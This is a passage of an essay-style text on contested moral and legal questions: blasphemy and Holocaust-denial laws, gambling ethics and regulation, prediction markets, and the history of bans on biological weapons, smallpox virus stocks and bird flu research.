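*E.S. v. Austria* (2018) concerned an insult to a minority religion. At seminars about Islam run by the far-right Freedom Party's education institute, a woman discussed Muhammad's marriage to Aisha, who was a child according to traditional accounts, and suggested that he was a paedophile. A Vienna court fined her €480 for disparaging a religious doctrine. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the fine. It accepted that the Austrian courts had weighed her freedom of expression against other people's religious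 feelings, and had found that she had made a sweeping judgement without enough facts. Critics replied that Aisha's age is a legitimate subject for historical and moral argument, and that a court should not require people to discuss it politely.

The court has never decided whether the Danish cartoons deserved protection. When a Moroccan man and two Moroccan associations complained in 2006 that Denmark had allowed them, the court rejected the case because the applicants were not under Danish jurisdiction. If Denmark had convicted the editor, he could have argued that his newspaper was contributing to a debate on a public issue, which usually gets strong protection. The government could have cited the Innsbruck film, and either side might have won. Because of the margin, the court can let one state permit a drawing and another fine its publisher without contradicting itself.

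But in 2022 the court ruled against Poland for fining the singer Dorota Rabczewska, known as Doda, who had said that the people who wrote the Bible were drunk on wine and had smoked some kind of herb. Polish judges had convicted her of offending religious feelings without showing that her remark threatened religious peace. The ruling makes the court's approach harder to predict, since her remark and the one about Muhammad both offended believers.

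### Denying the Holocaust

On 20 February 2006, while the protests over the cartoons continued, a court in Vienna sentenced the British writer David Irving to three years in prison for denying the Holocaust in two speeches he had given in Austria in 1989. Many Muslims saw a double standard, because Europeans had told them to tolerate insults to their prophet in the name of free speech, and a European court had imprisoned a man for his opinions about history. An Iranian newspaper had already announced a competition for cartoons about the Holocaust.

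The two cases differ in that Irving made false claims about history, whereas a drawing of a bomb in a turban is not straightforwardly true or false. But falsehood can't be the whole reason for the ban, since Austria permits other false claims, such as that the Earth is flat. Supporters of these laws argue that Holocaust denial accuses Jews of inventing the murder of their own families and helps to rehabilitate Nazism. This explains why the laws are strictest in countries such as Germany and Austria. In Germany, denying the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace carries a sentence of up to five years in prison. The United States has no such law, and the First Amendment would almost certainly prevent one.

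The European Court of Human Rights has also treated the Holocaust as a special case. It usually rejects complaints from people convicted of Holocaust denial. But in *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), it ruled ten to seven for a Turkish politician whom Switzerland had convicted for calling the Armenian genocide an "international lie". The majority thought that Switzerland had no direct link with the events of 1915 and that he had not called for hatred of Armenians. An Armenian could reasonably reply that the denial hurts her just as much in Switzerland as anywhere else.

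The position of the United Nations Human Rights Committee is harder to interpret. In 1996 it accepted France's conviction of Robert Faurisson, who had denied that the Nazis used gas chambers to kill Jews, but in a 2011 general comment it opposed laws that punish opinions about historical facts. One could reconcile the two by saying that states may punish denial when it stirs up hatred, but not simply because it is false.

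Evidence about the effects of banning Holocaust denial could matter to this debate. Opponents worry that trials give deniers publicity and let them pose as martyrs, while supporters think the bans keep denial out of respectable politics. Comparing countries is unlikely to show which side is right, because the countries with the most reason to fear a Nazi revival are also the most likely to have a ban. Some supporters would keep the law even if it had no measurable effect, as a way for the state to acknowledge what happened.

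### Denmark's law on scriptures

Denmark repealed its blasphemy law in 2017, but six years later it made mistreating scriptures an offence. Protesters had repeatedly burned copies of the Qur'an, sometimes in front of embassies, and Muslim governments demanded that Denmark stop them. TRT World's *After outrage in Muslim world, Denmark to enact law* reports that the justice minister, Peter Hummelgaard, gave national security as the main reason for the ban.

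Denmark's parliament passed the law in December 2023 by 94 votes to 77. The text in Retsinformation, the official Danish legal database, prohibits "improper treatment" of a scripture with significant religious importance for a recognised religious community, if the act is public or meant for a wider audience. Offenders face a fine or up to two years in prison.

According to Avaz's *Četiri danske stranke traže ukidanje zakona kojim se zabranjuje paljanje Kur'ana*, improper treatment under the Danish law includes burning, kicking or stabbing a Qur'an and wrapping it in pork, but not wrapping it in a rainbow flag. An artist may tear up a scripture if this is a minor part of a larger work. The law does not cover speech, writing or drawings, so a Danish newspaper could still print the twelve cartoons. The Danish parliament's legal affairs committee has asked about one borderline case, whether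 an artist could exhibit a work made before the law took effect by mistreating a Qur'an (Folketinget, 2025).

Supporters have some evidence that the ban worked. Avaz reports that Danish police recorded 483 incidents involving religious books and flags between 21 July and 24 October 2023, and that supporters counted only five book burnings in roughly the first three months after the law passed. The two figures measure different things, and protests might have declined anyway, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the law deterred people. This evidence does not answer the main objection, which Susie Jessen of the right-wing Denmark Democrats raised when four opposition parties called for repeal. She argued that Denmark should not let Arab countries dictate its laws, and that it gives up its own values if it gives way whenever Islamists apply pressure. On her view, the ban's success may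 make it worse, because it rewards the threats.

The first convictions under the law came after an incident at a political festival on the island of Bornholm in June 2024. One man tore pages from an English Qur'an and dropped the book in a puddle, in a live broadcast on the Facebook page of the anti-Islamic party Stram Kurs. A court fined him and the party's leader, Rasmus Paludan, 10,000 kroner (about $1,500) each, according to Dawn's *Denmark fines two for desecrating Holy Quran*, and Paludan said he had appealed. B.T.'s *Rasmus Paludan kræves igen dømt for at overtræde koranlov* (2026) reports that prosecutors were seeking another conviction under the law in September 2026, over Paludan's treatment of the Qur'an in front of embassies.

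Sweden has convicted Qur'an burners without a special law on scriptures. In February 2025 a Stockholm court found Salwan Najem guilty of agitation against an ethnic group for his part in four burnings. TRT World's *Sweden court convicts man for burning copies of Quran in 2023* quotes the judge as saying that there was wide scope for criticising a religion in a factual debate, but that the men had shown contempt for Muslims. The court treated burning the book as a means of insulting people, who were the victims of the offence. This principle seems clearer than Denmark's but can be hard to apply. TRT Haber's *İsveç'te Kur'an-ı Kerim'e saldıran Sandberg nefret suçundan hüküm giydi* reports that a Swedish court later convicted Jade Sandberg for burning a Qur'an but acquitted Sandberg of a charge over the words "We don't want Muslims on our streets".

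### Whose culture supports the limits?

Rulers who censor the press often say that free media are a Western value. In 1971 Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, told newspaper editors in Helsinki that press freedom had to come second to the needs of the country and its elected government. He later became the best-known defender of "Asian values", which he thought put the community ahead of the individual. In 1994 Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who became president four years later, replied that Asia had democratic traditions of its own and that the main obstacle to democracy there was the resistance of authoritarian rulers.

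Pew's figures support Kim more than Lee. In Singapore, 85% of people value an uncensored press, and 45% think their media are not very free or not free at all. If the restrictions simply reflected what Singaporeans wanted, fewer of them would see a gap between the press they value and the one they have. Since 2019 the government has also had the power to act against online statements that it considers false. Poushter and colleagues found that only 19% of Singaporeans think made-up news is a very big problem, the lowest share in any of the 35 countries. This could mean that the law is working or that there was never much of a problem to solve.

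Many citizens also want limits on what may be said. When Pew surveyed people in 38 countries in 2015, a median of 80% said people should be able to criticise the government's policies. Only 35% would allow public statements that offended their own religion or beliefs, though 77% of Americans would. Before Denmark passed its scripture law, the polling company Voxmeter asked 1,000 Danes about it. TRT World's *Half of Danish population supports ban on Quran burning* reports that 50.2% were in favour and 35% against. Many people seem to want a press that can attack the government but not their faith. A ruler who cites culture to defend a blasphemy law may therefore be describing his citizens' views accurately, even if he misrepresents them when he uses the same defence for jailing a reporter who exposed a bribe.

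Public support can itself be partly a product of censorship. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone made almost no difference, because few students looked at the blocked foreign news sites. Others received temporary encouragement to read those sites, including rewards for answering questions about the news. They kept reading after the rewards ended, and became more critical of the government. A survey taken before the experiment would have found little demand for uncensored news, but demand grew once students had read some.

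It therefore matters whether people can safely argue against a limit. Danes who oppose the scripture law can speak against it, draw cartoons about it and vote for parties that promise to repeal it. In Pakistan, Salman Taseer, the governor of Punjab, publicly criticised the blasphemy law and supported a Christian woman sentenced to death under it. In January 2011 one of his bodyguards shot him dead, and lawyers threw rose petals over the killer when he arrived at court. The lawyers' support for the law was plainly sincere, but few Pakistani politicians have dared to criticise it since, so nobody knows how much support it would keep in an open debate.

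## Gambling

People disagree about gambling as much as about almost anything, though it often appears on lists of things that everyone knows to be harmful. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, majorities in ten of the 25 countries called gambling morally wrong, including 89% of Indonesians, 83% of Indians, 78% of South Koreans and 71% of Italians. In another ten, majorities said it was acceptable or not a moral issue. Canadians objected least, at 27%.

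Religion explains only part of this pattern. Islam forbids gambling, and Indonesia and Turkey (81%) are mostly Muslim. But Italy and Poland are both mostly Catholic, and only 41% of Poles object. South Koreans, many of whom have no religion, object almost as often as Turks.

Half of American adults say gambling is not a moral issue, 29% call it wrong, and 20% call it acceptable, according to Evans and Corichi's *Appendix* (2026). In most countries, women and older people tend to object more. In the United States, however, men and women hardly differ, and adults under 30 object slightly more (33%) than those aged 50 to 64 (26%).

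Americans have recently become less tolerant of gambling. In Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, 63% called it morally acceptable in 2001, 71% in both 2020 and 2022, and 63% again in 2025. In May 2026 the share fell to 57%, the lowest Gallup has recorded. Some of that last drop may have little to do with gambling, because acceptance of birth control fell too, by seven points. But the share of Americans who say they gambled in the past year has also fallen, from 64% in 2016 to 45% in Gallup's *Fewer U.S. Adults Say They Gamble*. Those figures come from telephone interviews. The share was 53% in a parallel online survey, where people may be franker.

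### Why people object

In Arabia before Islam, men drew marked arrows for shares of a slaughtered camel, and some gave the meat they won to the poor. The game was called maysir, a word Muslims now use for gambling in general. According to the second chapter of the Qur'an, wine and maysir bring people some benefit, but the sin in them is greater. The fifth chapter forbids both, on the grounds that they stir up hatred and distract people from God and prayer. A devout Muslim can therefore accept that a lottery pays for a hospital and still think the lottery is wrong. Someone who isn't religious might also worry about hatred between winners and losers, but would not count missed prayers as a harm.

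Some seventeenth-century Puritans argued that drawing lots was an appeal to God's judgement, so nobody should do it for fun. The English clergyman Thomas Gataker replied in 1619 that the fall of a lot was a natural event like any other. A more lasting Protestant objection is that gambling winnings are unearned. On this view, people should get money through work, fair exchange or gifts, while a winning gambler takes the losers' money and gives them nothing in return. Defenders answer that heirs don't earn their money either, and that the losers agreed to the game. But someone who leaves money in a will wants the heir to have it, whereas gamblers each hope to keep their own stake and take everyone else's.

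The Catholic catechism is more lenient, and accepts games of chance unless they are unfair or cost people money that they or their dependants need. American opinion partly fits this difference. Evans and Corichi found that 40% of white evangelical Protestants call gambling wrong, compared with 15% of white Catholics. But so do 35% of Hispanic Catholics, who have the same catechism.

Other people object mainly to the businesses that sell gambling. *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling* (Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes how online operators collect detailed data on each customer's habits and use it to design and advertise their games, while customers often can't tell what an evening's play is likely to cost. Some products also take much of their revenue from people who can least afford to lose. This objection to exploitation would not apply to four friends playing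 poker for small change, though a strict Muslim would object to that game as well.

Gambling can also be addictive. The World Health Organization and the American Psychiatric Association both recognise gambling disorder, in which a person keeps gambling despite serious damage to their life. The WHO's description adds that the person loses control over gambling and puts it ahead of other interests. Some games make this more likely because they are fast and continuous, show near misses, and present a payout of 40 pence on a £1 stake as a win. How many people become addicted, and to which games, are non-moral facts. A game that addicted nobody would avoid this objection, but not the objection that its winners' money is unearned.

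### Leisure, choice and public money

Most gamblers lose modest sums and, like people who buy a cinema ticket, get something for their money, such as a more exciting match, an evening with friends or a few days of imagining a different life. In Gallup's telephone survey, only 7% of past-year gamblers said they sometimes gambled more than they should, as did 10% of those surveyed online.

Surveys of this kind can also make gambling look safer than it is. Sacred Heart University's *SHU 2026 Nationwide Sports Gambling Poll Report* (2026) found that 75.6% of Americans reported no effect of sports betting on their own finances, but only 36.4% had placed a bet in the past year. If everyone else reported no effect, only about a third of these bettors did. People who lose money gradually may not notice the effect, and those who do notice may not want to admit it.

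Defenders also argue that adults may spend their own money as they like. This argument supports permitting gambling but doesn't show that gambling is good for the gambler. Mill thought the state had to tolerate gambling itself but was unsure whether a person should be free to run a gambling house, because the owner profits by encouraging other people's weaknesses. His doubt applies even more to a company that can send an offer to a customer's phone at two in the morning. The argument from choice is also weaker for customers who have been trying to stop.

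Governments often defend legal gambling as a source of public money. According to Wardle and colleagues, more than 80% of countries permit some form of it, and state-owned operators often give the treasury or good causes over half of what players lose. Multiple studies have found that poorer people contribute a larger share of their income to this revenue than richer people do. Governments that come to depend on the revenue tend to regulate the industry weakly.

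Subtracting the cost of gambling harm from tax revenue does not show how much a country gains from gambling. The British government collected roughly £3.4 billion in gambling duties in 2023–24. *Effects of interventional public health laws and regulations* (Fisher, Piper et al., 2025) cites an official estimate, which it describes as conservative, that gambling harm costs between £1.05 billion and £1.77 billion a year in England alone. The duties are money that people in Britain already had, and some of them would have spent it on other things that the government taxes, while depression or divorce caused by gambling leaves somebody worse off without making anyone else richer.

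Prohibition has problems too. Commercial gambling is illegal in Indonesia, but people there can easily reach foreign gambling sites online. Supporters of legalisation argue that a licensed company at least has to check its customers' ages and pay its winners. India's parliament instead banned online games played for money in August 2025, whether they depend on luck or skill.

### How much harm gambling does

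The Lancet commission is a group of experts whom the medical journal *The Lancet Public Health* asked to examine gambling. They combined the results of surveys from around the world and estimated that 46.2% of adults had gambled in the past year. About 80 million adults had a gambling disorder or a similar problem, and about 449 million had experienced at least one symptom or bad consequence of gambling.

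The larger figure includes people with very mild problems, since someone who occasionally had a single symptom would count. But the surveys probably miss some serious cases. Wardle and colleagues think the surveys tend to underestimate harm, and many countries have none. The estimates also leave out partners and children, who may lose their home because of someone else's gambling.

The risk varies greatly between games. The commission estimated that 15.8% of adults who play online casino games or slot machines may have a gambling disorder, compared with 8.9% of those who bet on sports. The games may not cause all of these problems, because people who already find it hard to stop may prefer the fastest games. A sociology researcher told Science Media Centre Spain that the commission's work is not a study but the position of a group of experts who want governments to treat gambling as a public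 health matter. That description fits the commission's recommendations, which include limits on advertising and on how much people can bet, and which depend on a judgement that health should come before revenue. Other researchers can check its estimates of how many people gamble without sharing that judgement.

American sports betting gives better evidence of cause and effect. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had stopped most states from allowing it. States then legalised it at different times, so researchers could compare how people's finances changed in states that had just legalised it and in states that had not.

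*Gambling Away Stability* (Baker et al., 2024) examined the bank and card transactions of about 230,000 households. After betting was legalised, people paid for their bets by saving less, rather than by cutting back on other gambling or entertainment. For every dollar households spent on betting, they put about two dollars less into investments such as shares. It is hard to explain why investment fell by more than the amount spent on betting, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. Households that were already short of money also ran up more credit card debt and overdrew their accounts more often.

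*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (2024), by Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio, used credit records covering about seven million Americans. Average credit scores fell by only about 0.3% after legalisation, though by more where people could bet online. But the likelihood of bankruptcy rose by between 25% and 30%. Fewer than two American adults in a thousand go bankrupt in a normal year, so this means roughly one more bankruptcy a year for every 2,000 adults. Many of the states legalised betting during the pandemic, which also affected household finances, and comparing states can't fully separate the two effects. Still, both studies found, using different records, that legalisation damaged household finances.

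We would expect a very small average effect and a large rise in bankruptcies if most people lost little and a few lost a lot.

### The same losses, shared differently

Suppose a hundred people each stake 10 a week on a game that returns 90% of the money as prizes. Together they stake 52,000 a year and lose 5,200. If the losses are spread evenly, each person loses 52 a year, or 1 a week.

Suppose the group stakes the same total, but five people stake 100 a week each and the other 95 stake a little over 5. The five heavy players bear half the losses, so they lose 520 each, while the others lose about 27 each.

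Suppose each player gets fun worth 60 a year from the game. When the losses are even, every player is better off by 8, for a total gain of 800. When they are uneven, 95 players are better off by about 33 each and five are worse off by 460 each. The total gain is still 800, because in both cases the fun is worth 6,000 and the players lose 5,200. Anyone who judges the game only by this total has to call the two versions equally beneficial.

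Few people would accept that. Losing 520 probably hurts more than ten times as much as losing 52, because the larger loss is more likely to include the rent. Heavy losses can also lead to loans, lies and arguments at home. If this further damage equals more than 160 for each of the five, it outweighs the total gain of 800, and the game does more harm than good. Some people would object even if the total remained positive, because they think a little fun for 95 people can't justify ruining five.

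A defender of the game could reply that heavy players probably enjoy it more than the others, since they play so much more. That may be true of a rich enthusiast who would happily lose 520 on a hobby, but it is less plausible for someone who has promised four times to stop. The more careful desire theories give her wish to stop more weight than her urge to place the next bet. A hedonist would need to know how she feels during the rest of the week.

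Actual losses may be even more concentrated than in the example. Wardle and colleagues cite an American study in which 5.7% of sports bettors accounted for 80% of spending. If six of the hundred players bore 80% of the losses, they would lose about 690 each and the other 94 about 11 each. Gambling would be a cheap hobby for those 94, and they could truthfully tell a pollster that it had never harmed them.

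The example also leaves out whoever receives the 5,200. If the money pays for a children's hospital, the game looks better in the wider sense of "beneficial", but the heavy losers are no better off. So we can't say whether gambling is beneficial without knowing how much each player loses, how much they can afford to lose, and where the money goes. Two people who agreed on all of that could still disagree about how many small pleasures outweigh one serious harm.

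### Raffles, insurance and shares

Wardle and colleagues define gambling as staking money, or something else of value, on an uncertain event in the hope of winning more. A raffle at a village fête fits this definition, though many people who buy tickets wouldn't think of it as gambling. British law lets the organisers hold a small raffle without a licence. The tickets may be a worse bet than a slot machine, because the organisers often keep most of the money. But the draw happens only once, so people can't keep playing to win back their losses, and most buyers regard part of the price as a gift.

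Insurance also involves paying money that may or may not come back, and people once condemned it as gambling. French law banned life insurance in 1681. In eighteenth-century London, people bet on the deaths of public figures by buying insurance on their lives. Parliament stopped this in 1774 by requiring the buyer of a life policy to have an interest in the insured person's survival, as a wife has in her husband's. *Morals and Markets* (Zelizer, 1979) describes how many Americans in the early nineteenth century still thought life insurance was a wager on death and showed a lack of trust in God. By the end of the century, clergymen were recommending it as the duty of a responsible husband.

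The rule of 1774 distinguishes a gambler, who takes on a new risk, from a homeowner who insures against fire, who already has the risk and pays to reduce it. Suppose her house is worth £200,000, the chance of its burning down this year is one in a thousand, and the policy costs £250. On average the insurer pays out £200 per policy, or 80% of the price, which is less than the 90% returned by the invented game. The policy is still sensible, because losing £250 hardly affects her and losing the house would ruin her. The average loss per pound therefore doesn't show whether something is gambling, or whether it is good for the buyer.

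Many Muslim scholars think ordinary commercial insurance is too close to maysir (gambling), because customers may pay for years and receive nothing. In 1985 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of legal scholars from Muslim countries, rejected commercial insurance but approved mutual schemes, in which members contribute to a shared fund that compensates those who suffer a loss. A family whose house burns down may receive the same amount under either arrangement.

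Buying shares comes closer to the commission's definition than insurance does, since the buyer risks money on an uncertain future and hopes for more. The usual reply is that companies make things people want, so all the shareholders can gain together, whereas one gambler's winnings come out of other gamblers' losses. This reply works well for someone who holds shares for thirty years but badly for day traders, who buy and sell within hours. *Day Trading for a Living?* (Fernando Chague, Rodrigo De-Losso and Bruno Giovannetti, 2020) studied people in Brazil who took up day trading in futures, contracts whose value in this case followed a share index. Of those who kept trading for more than 300 days, 97% lost money.

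Some investors hold shares for thirty years, day traders sell them the same day, and others sell after a week, a month or a year. It isn't clear at what point this becomes gambling. Whether each practice is beneficial is a separate question, and sometimes an easier one. A person can be unsure whether day trading is gambling but quite sure that it is bad for most people who try it.

### Prediction markets

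On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on a candidate's victory costs 60 cents, traders as a group think she has roughly a 60% chance of winning. In a poll from June and July 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 2% of American adults had used an online prediction market in the past year to bet on something other than sports.

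Supporters argue that contract prices give everybody useful forecasts, because people who know something can profit by trading on it. A business can also use the contracts as insurance, for instance by buying one that pays out if the government raises a tariff. Both arguments are weak for a contract on a basketball game, because the forecast matters mainly to other bettors and hardly anyone has a loss to insure against.

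Americans disagree about what to call prediction markets. The National Council on Problem Gambling's *National Survey Finds Widespread Gambling Participation Before Age 21 Amid Public Concern* reports that 24% chose financial forecasting and 18% investing. The council, which runs a helpline for gamblers, regards the markets as effectively gambling. Its director of government relations, Cole Wogoman, points to their "financial stakes, uncertain outcomes, and repeated participation", though day trading has these features too. People may be able to agree on rules for the markets without agreeing on what to call them. The council's *National Survey Finds Broad Public Support for Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that more than four in five Americans wanted prediction markets to meet consumer protection standards comparable to those for gambling.

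In American law, whether an activity is called gambling affects who regulates it. States license and tax gambling, while a federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, regulates trading in futures and similar contracts. The commission may forbid contracts that involve "gaming" if they are against the public interest, and in 2023 it used this power to stop the exchange Kalshi from offering contracts on which party would control Congress. Kalshi sued, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that an election is not a game, so a contract on one is not gaming. The commission dropped its appeal in May 2025. By then Kalshi was also selling contracts on sport, which soon made up most of its trade.

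Several states accused Kalshi of running a sports betting business without a licence. Kalshi replied that it was a federally regulated exchange and state gambling laws did not apply. Judges have ruled both ways. In April 2025 a federal judge in New Jersey blocked the state from acting against the company while the case continued, but in August another federal judge refused to block Maryland. In January 2026 a Massachusetts judge sided with the state, which wanted to stop Kalshi from offering sports contracts there without a gambling licence. The following month the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, under a new chairman, told an appeals court that it alone had authority over these markets.

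Other countries have classified prediction markets differently from the United States. Britain's Gambling Commission treats a site where customers bet against one another as a betting exchange, which needs a gambling licence. Singapore blocked the prediction market Polymarket in January 2025 as an illegal gambling site. A contract on a football match pays the same amount under any of these rules, but the classification can determine whether a 19-year-old may buy it, because Kalshi accepts customers from the age of 18 and most American states that license sports betting require them to be 21.

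## Biological weapons and the research that defends against them

No government today claims a right to spread disease on purpose. The United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have all joined a treaty that bans biological weapons, which use germs or poisons from living things to harm people, animals or crops. But governments argue about what the ban covers. The hardest cases involve laboratories that keep dangerous germs, or make them more dangerous, to protect people from them.

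### Why people condemn these weapons

The laws of war require armies to aim at soldiers rather than civilians, but a disease infects both. A contagious disease can also spread to neutral countries, or back to the army that released it. A third objection, much older than any knowledge of germs, is that poison is a treacherous way to kill because the victim can't see it coming or fight back. France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed in 1675 not to use poisoned bullets, and the Hague rules of 1899 banned poison in war altogether.

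The first two objections don't apply equally to every biological weapon. Some germs don't spread from person to person, so they can't start an epidemic. In the 1960s American military planners were also interested in diseases that would disable enemy soldiers for a week or two and kill few of them, which supporters thought more humane than shelling. Someone who judges weapons only by how many people they kill might have to agree. The best reply is practical. Soldiers who fall ill in an attack can't tell at first whether the disease is mild, so their commanders may respond as if it were the worst. "No germs at all" is also an easier rule to keep than "only mild ones", because an army that can produce the mild ones knows much of what it needs to produce the others.

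### From the Geneva Protocol to the Convention

In 1925, after the gas attacks of the First World War, governments met in Geneva to discuss the arms trade. According to the NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, the United States proposed banning exports of poison gas, France suggested banning its use in war instead, and Poland asked the conference to add bacteriological weapons. The result was the *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), usually called the Geneva Protocol. It describes gas as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world" and extends the ban to germs, which hardly any army had yet tried to use.

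The Geneva Protocol had large gaps. It belonged to the laws of war and did not stop states from acquiring or stockpiling the weapons, as Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Many governments, including those of Britain, France and the Soviet Union, also joined with reservations. They would keep the promise only towards other members, and only until an enemy broke it. In practice they had agreed not to use the weapons first. Many have since withdrawn these reservations, and 146 states now belong to the Protocol.

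Several states developed biological weapons while the Geneva Protocol was in force. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, killed thousands of prisoners in experiments in occupied China and spread plague in Chinese cities. After the Second World War, the United States gave the scientists responsible immunity from prosecution in return for their data. Britain tested a biological weapon on a Scottish island that stayed closed to the public until 1990. The United States started its own programme during the war, continued it for a quarter of a century, and did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

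In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". His advisers had also told him that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them, and that renouncing them might discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap way to kill on a large scale. The decision is weaker evidence of a moral change than it seems, because the United States lost very little by it.

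The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and keeping biological weapons, and its preamble calls their use "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". The convention had 189 members in December 2025, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, though SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives the total as 190. CBW Events (2025), a website that follows the negotiations, lists Comoros and Kiribati as the latest to join. Israel has never signed, and Egypt has signed but not ratified.

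This near-universal agreement is recent. The United States still had biological weapons ready for use in the late 1960s. The agreement is also less solid than the Convention's membership suggests. The Soviet Union helped draft the Convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s while it was a member, and Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified, produced biological weapons before the Gulf War of 1991.

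All these governments hid what they were doing, presumably because they expected other countries to condemn it. Their secrecy is good evidence that a public standard existed, but not that the officials who professed it believed in it, since signing a treaty only shows what a government is willing to support publicly.

### The purpose test

Article I of the Convention bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", but it does not list banned germs. Prophylactic means intended to prevent disease, as vaccines are.

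A list of banned germs would be easier to check, but it would miss any germ discovered or created after the drafters finished. It would also stop hospitals and vaccine makers from holding the listed germs, which they need to diagnose patients and test their products. Under Article I, whether a germ is legal to hold depends on what people intend to do with it. This test of purpose can also be a model for defining other things that can both help and harm.

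Somebody has to judge whether a stock of germs is meant for defence or for weapons. Suppose a defence ministry keeps enough of a germ for ten vaccine tests a year, which is clearly justified. The next year it doubles the stock, explaining that it may need to repeat some tests, and it keeps doubling it every year. After twenty years it has about a million times as much, which clearly isn't justified. A fair-minded inspector would have no firm opinion about some of the amounts in between. Intent causes a different problem, because two ministries could have identical stocks and opposite plans. The inspector would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the amounts match the vaccine tests the ministry has reported, and whether it tried to hide the laboratory.

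American officials faced this suspicion in 2001, when The New York Times reported that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs in it. They said they had to understand how the bomb worked to be able to defend people against it. Critics pointed out that the second clause of Article I, which bans weapons designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes, makes no exception for protective work. The officials could answer that a copy built for study is not designed for hostile purposes, but they would probably not have accepted that answer from Iran.

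The Convention has no inspectors to settle such arguments. Members can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes that any of its five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia asked the Council to investigate laboratories in Ukraine that the United States had supported. The American and Ukrainian governments said the laboratories did ordinary public health work. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. Members of the Convention tried to agree on inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets. They are now negotiating again. CBW Events (2026) reports that they have provisionally agreed on parts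 of a draft report, but no state is bound by those parts unless all agree on the whole.

### The last stocks of smallpox

Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people who caught it. A worldwide vaccination campaign ended its natural spread in 1977. The following year, however, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught the disease in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory. She was the last person known to have died of it. Laboratories then destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two stores, which are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at a Russian research centre near Novosibirsk.

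Governments have been postponing the destruction of the smallpox virus stocks for more than thirty years. WHO originally planned it for 1993 but gave way to pressure from the United States and other rich countries, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. In 1994 a ten-member WHO committee unanimously recommended destruction. It believed, according to Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*, that the danger of an accident or an attack outweighed the value of research, especially as scientists could study the disease without live virus. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, set a new date of June 1999, but its *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary, retention" without a new date.

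People who want the remaining smallpox virus destroyed argue that this would prevent it from escaping from a laboratory. Parker's death shows that the danger is real. Smallpox vaccines contain a related virus, so doctors could still vaccinate people after the stocks were destroyed. Some governments also object that two powerful states hold something that threatens everyone else. Global Health Watch's *Smallpox eradication* describes these governments' alarm in 2005 at American plans to alter the virus genetically, which WHO's rules now forbid.

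People who want to keep the virus answer that smallpox could return from another source, and that researchers need the virus to develop better treatments. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that workers at an American facility found 16 forgotten vials in 2014, six of which contained live smallpox virus. Other countries might also hold forgotten or hidden samples. With advances in biology, a skilled group might one day recreate the virus, so destroying the two known stocks would not guarantee that it was gone.

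The possibility of recreating the virus supports both sides. If someone could recreate it, destroying it would improve safety less than supporters of destruction hope. But scientists could also recreate it in an emergency, which weakens the case for keeping it now.

How much smallpox research needs live virus is mainly a scientific question, and WHO's expert advisers have given different answers for different kinds of research. In 2018 most of them thought researchers no longer needed live virus to develop safer vaccines, beyond the studies already approved. They were divided about diagnostic tests. Most thought researchers did need it to develop drugs, and they particularly wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, which American regulators had approved that July. Someone who rejected the research in principle would have had no reason to distinguish between vaccines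 and drugs.

The argument for smallpox research grew stronger when mpox, a related disease, began to spread around the world in 2022. WHO reported that in May 2024 its member states said the research had helped in the mpox emergencies and should continue. The benefit varied between products, though. Two trials reported in 2024 found that tecovirimat did not heal mpox sores faster than a placebo.

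WHO inspects both stores every two years, which gives other countries some reason to trust them. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced in January that the United States had left the organisation. Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter arguing that this put Americans at greater risk, because WHO sets the safety standards for both laboratories. WHO inspectors still visited Atlanta in April and May, but other governments can't be sure how long the United States will keep allowing inspections by an organisation it has left.

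### The bird flu experiments of 2011

By 2011 a strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Nearly all had caught it from birds, because it rarely spread between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States wanted to know whether that could change. Each team produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do.

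An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the results without the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers around the world agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments. In March, after seeing revised papers, the board approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six, and the journals published both.

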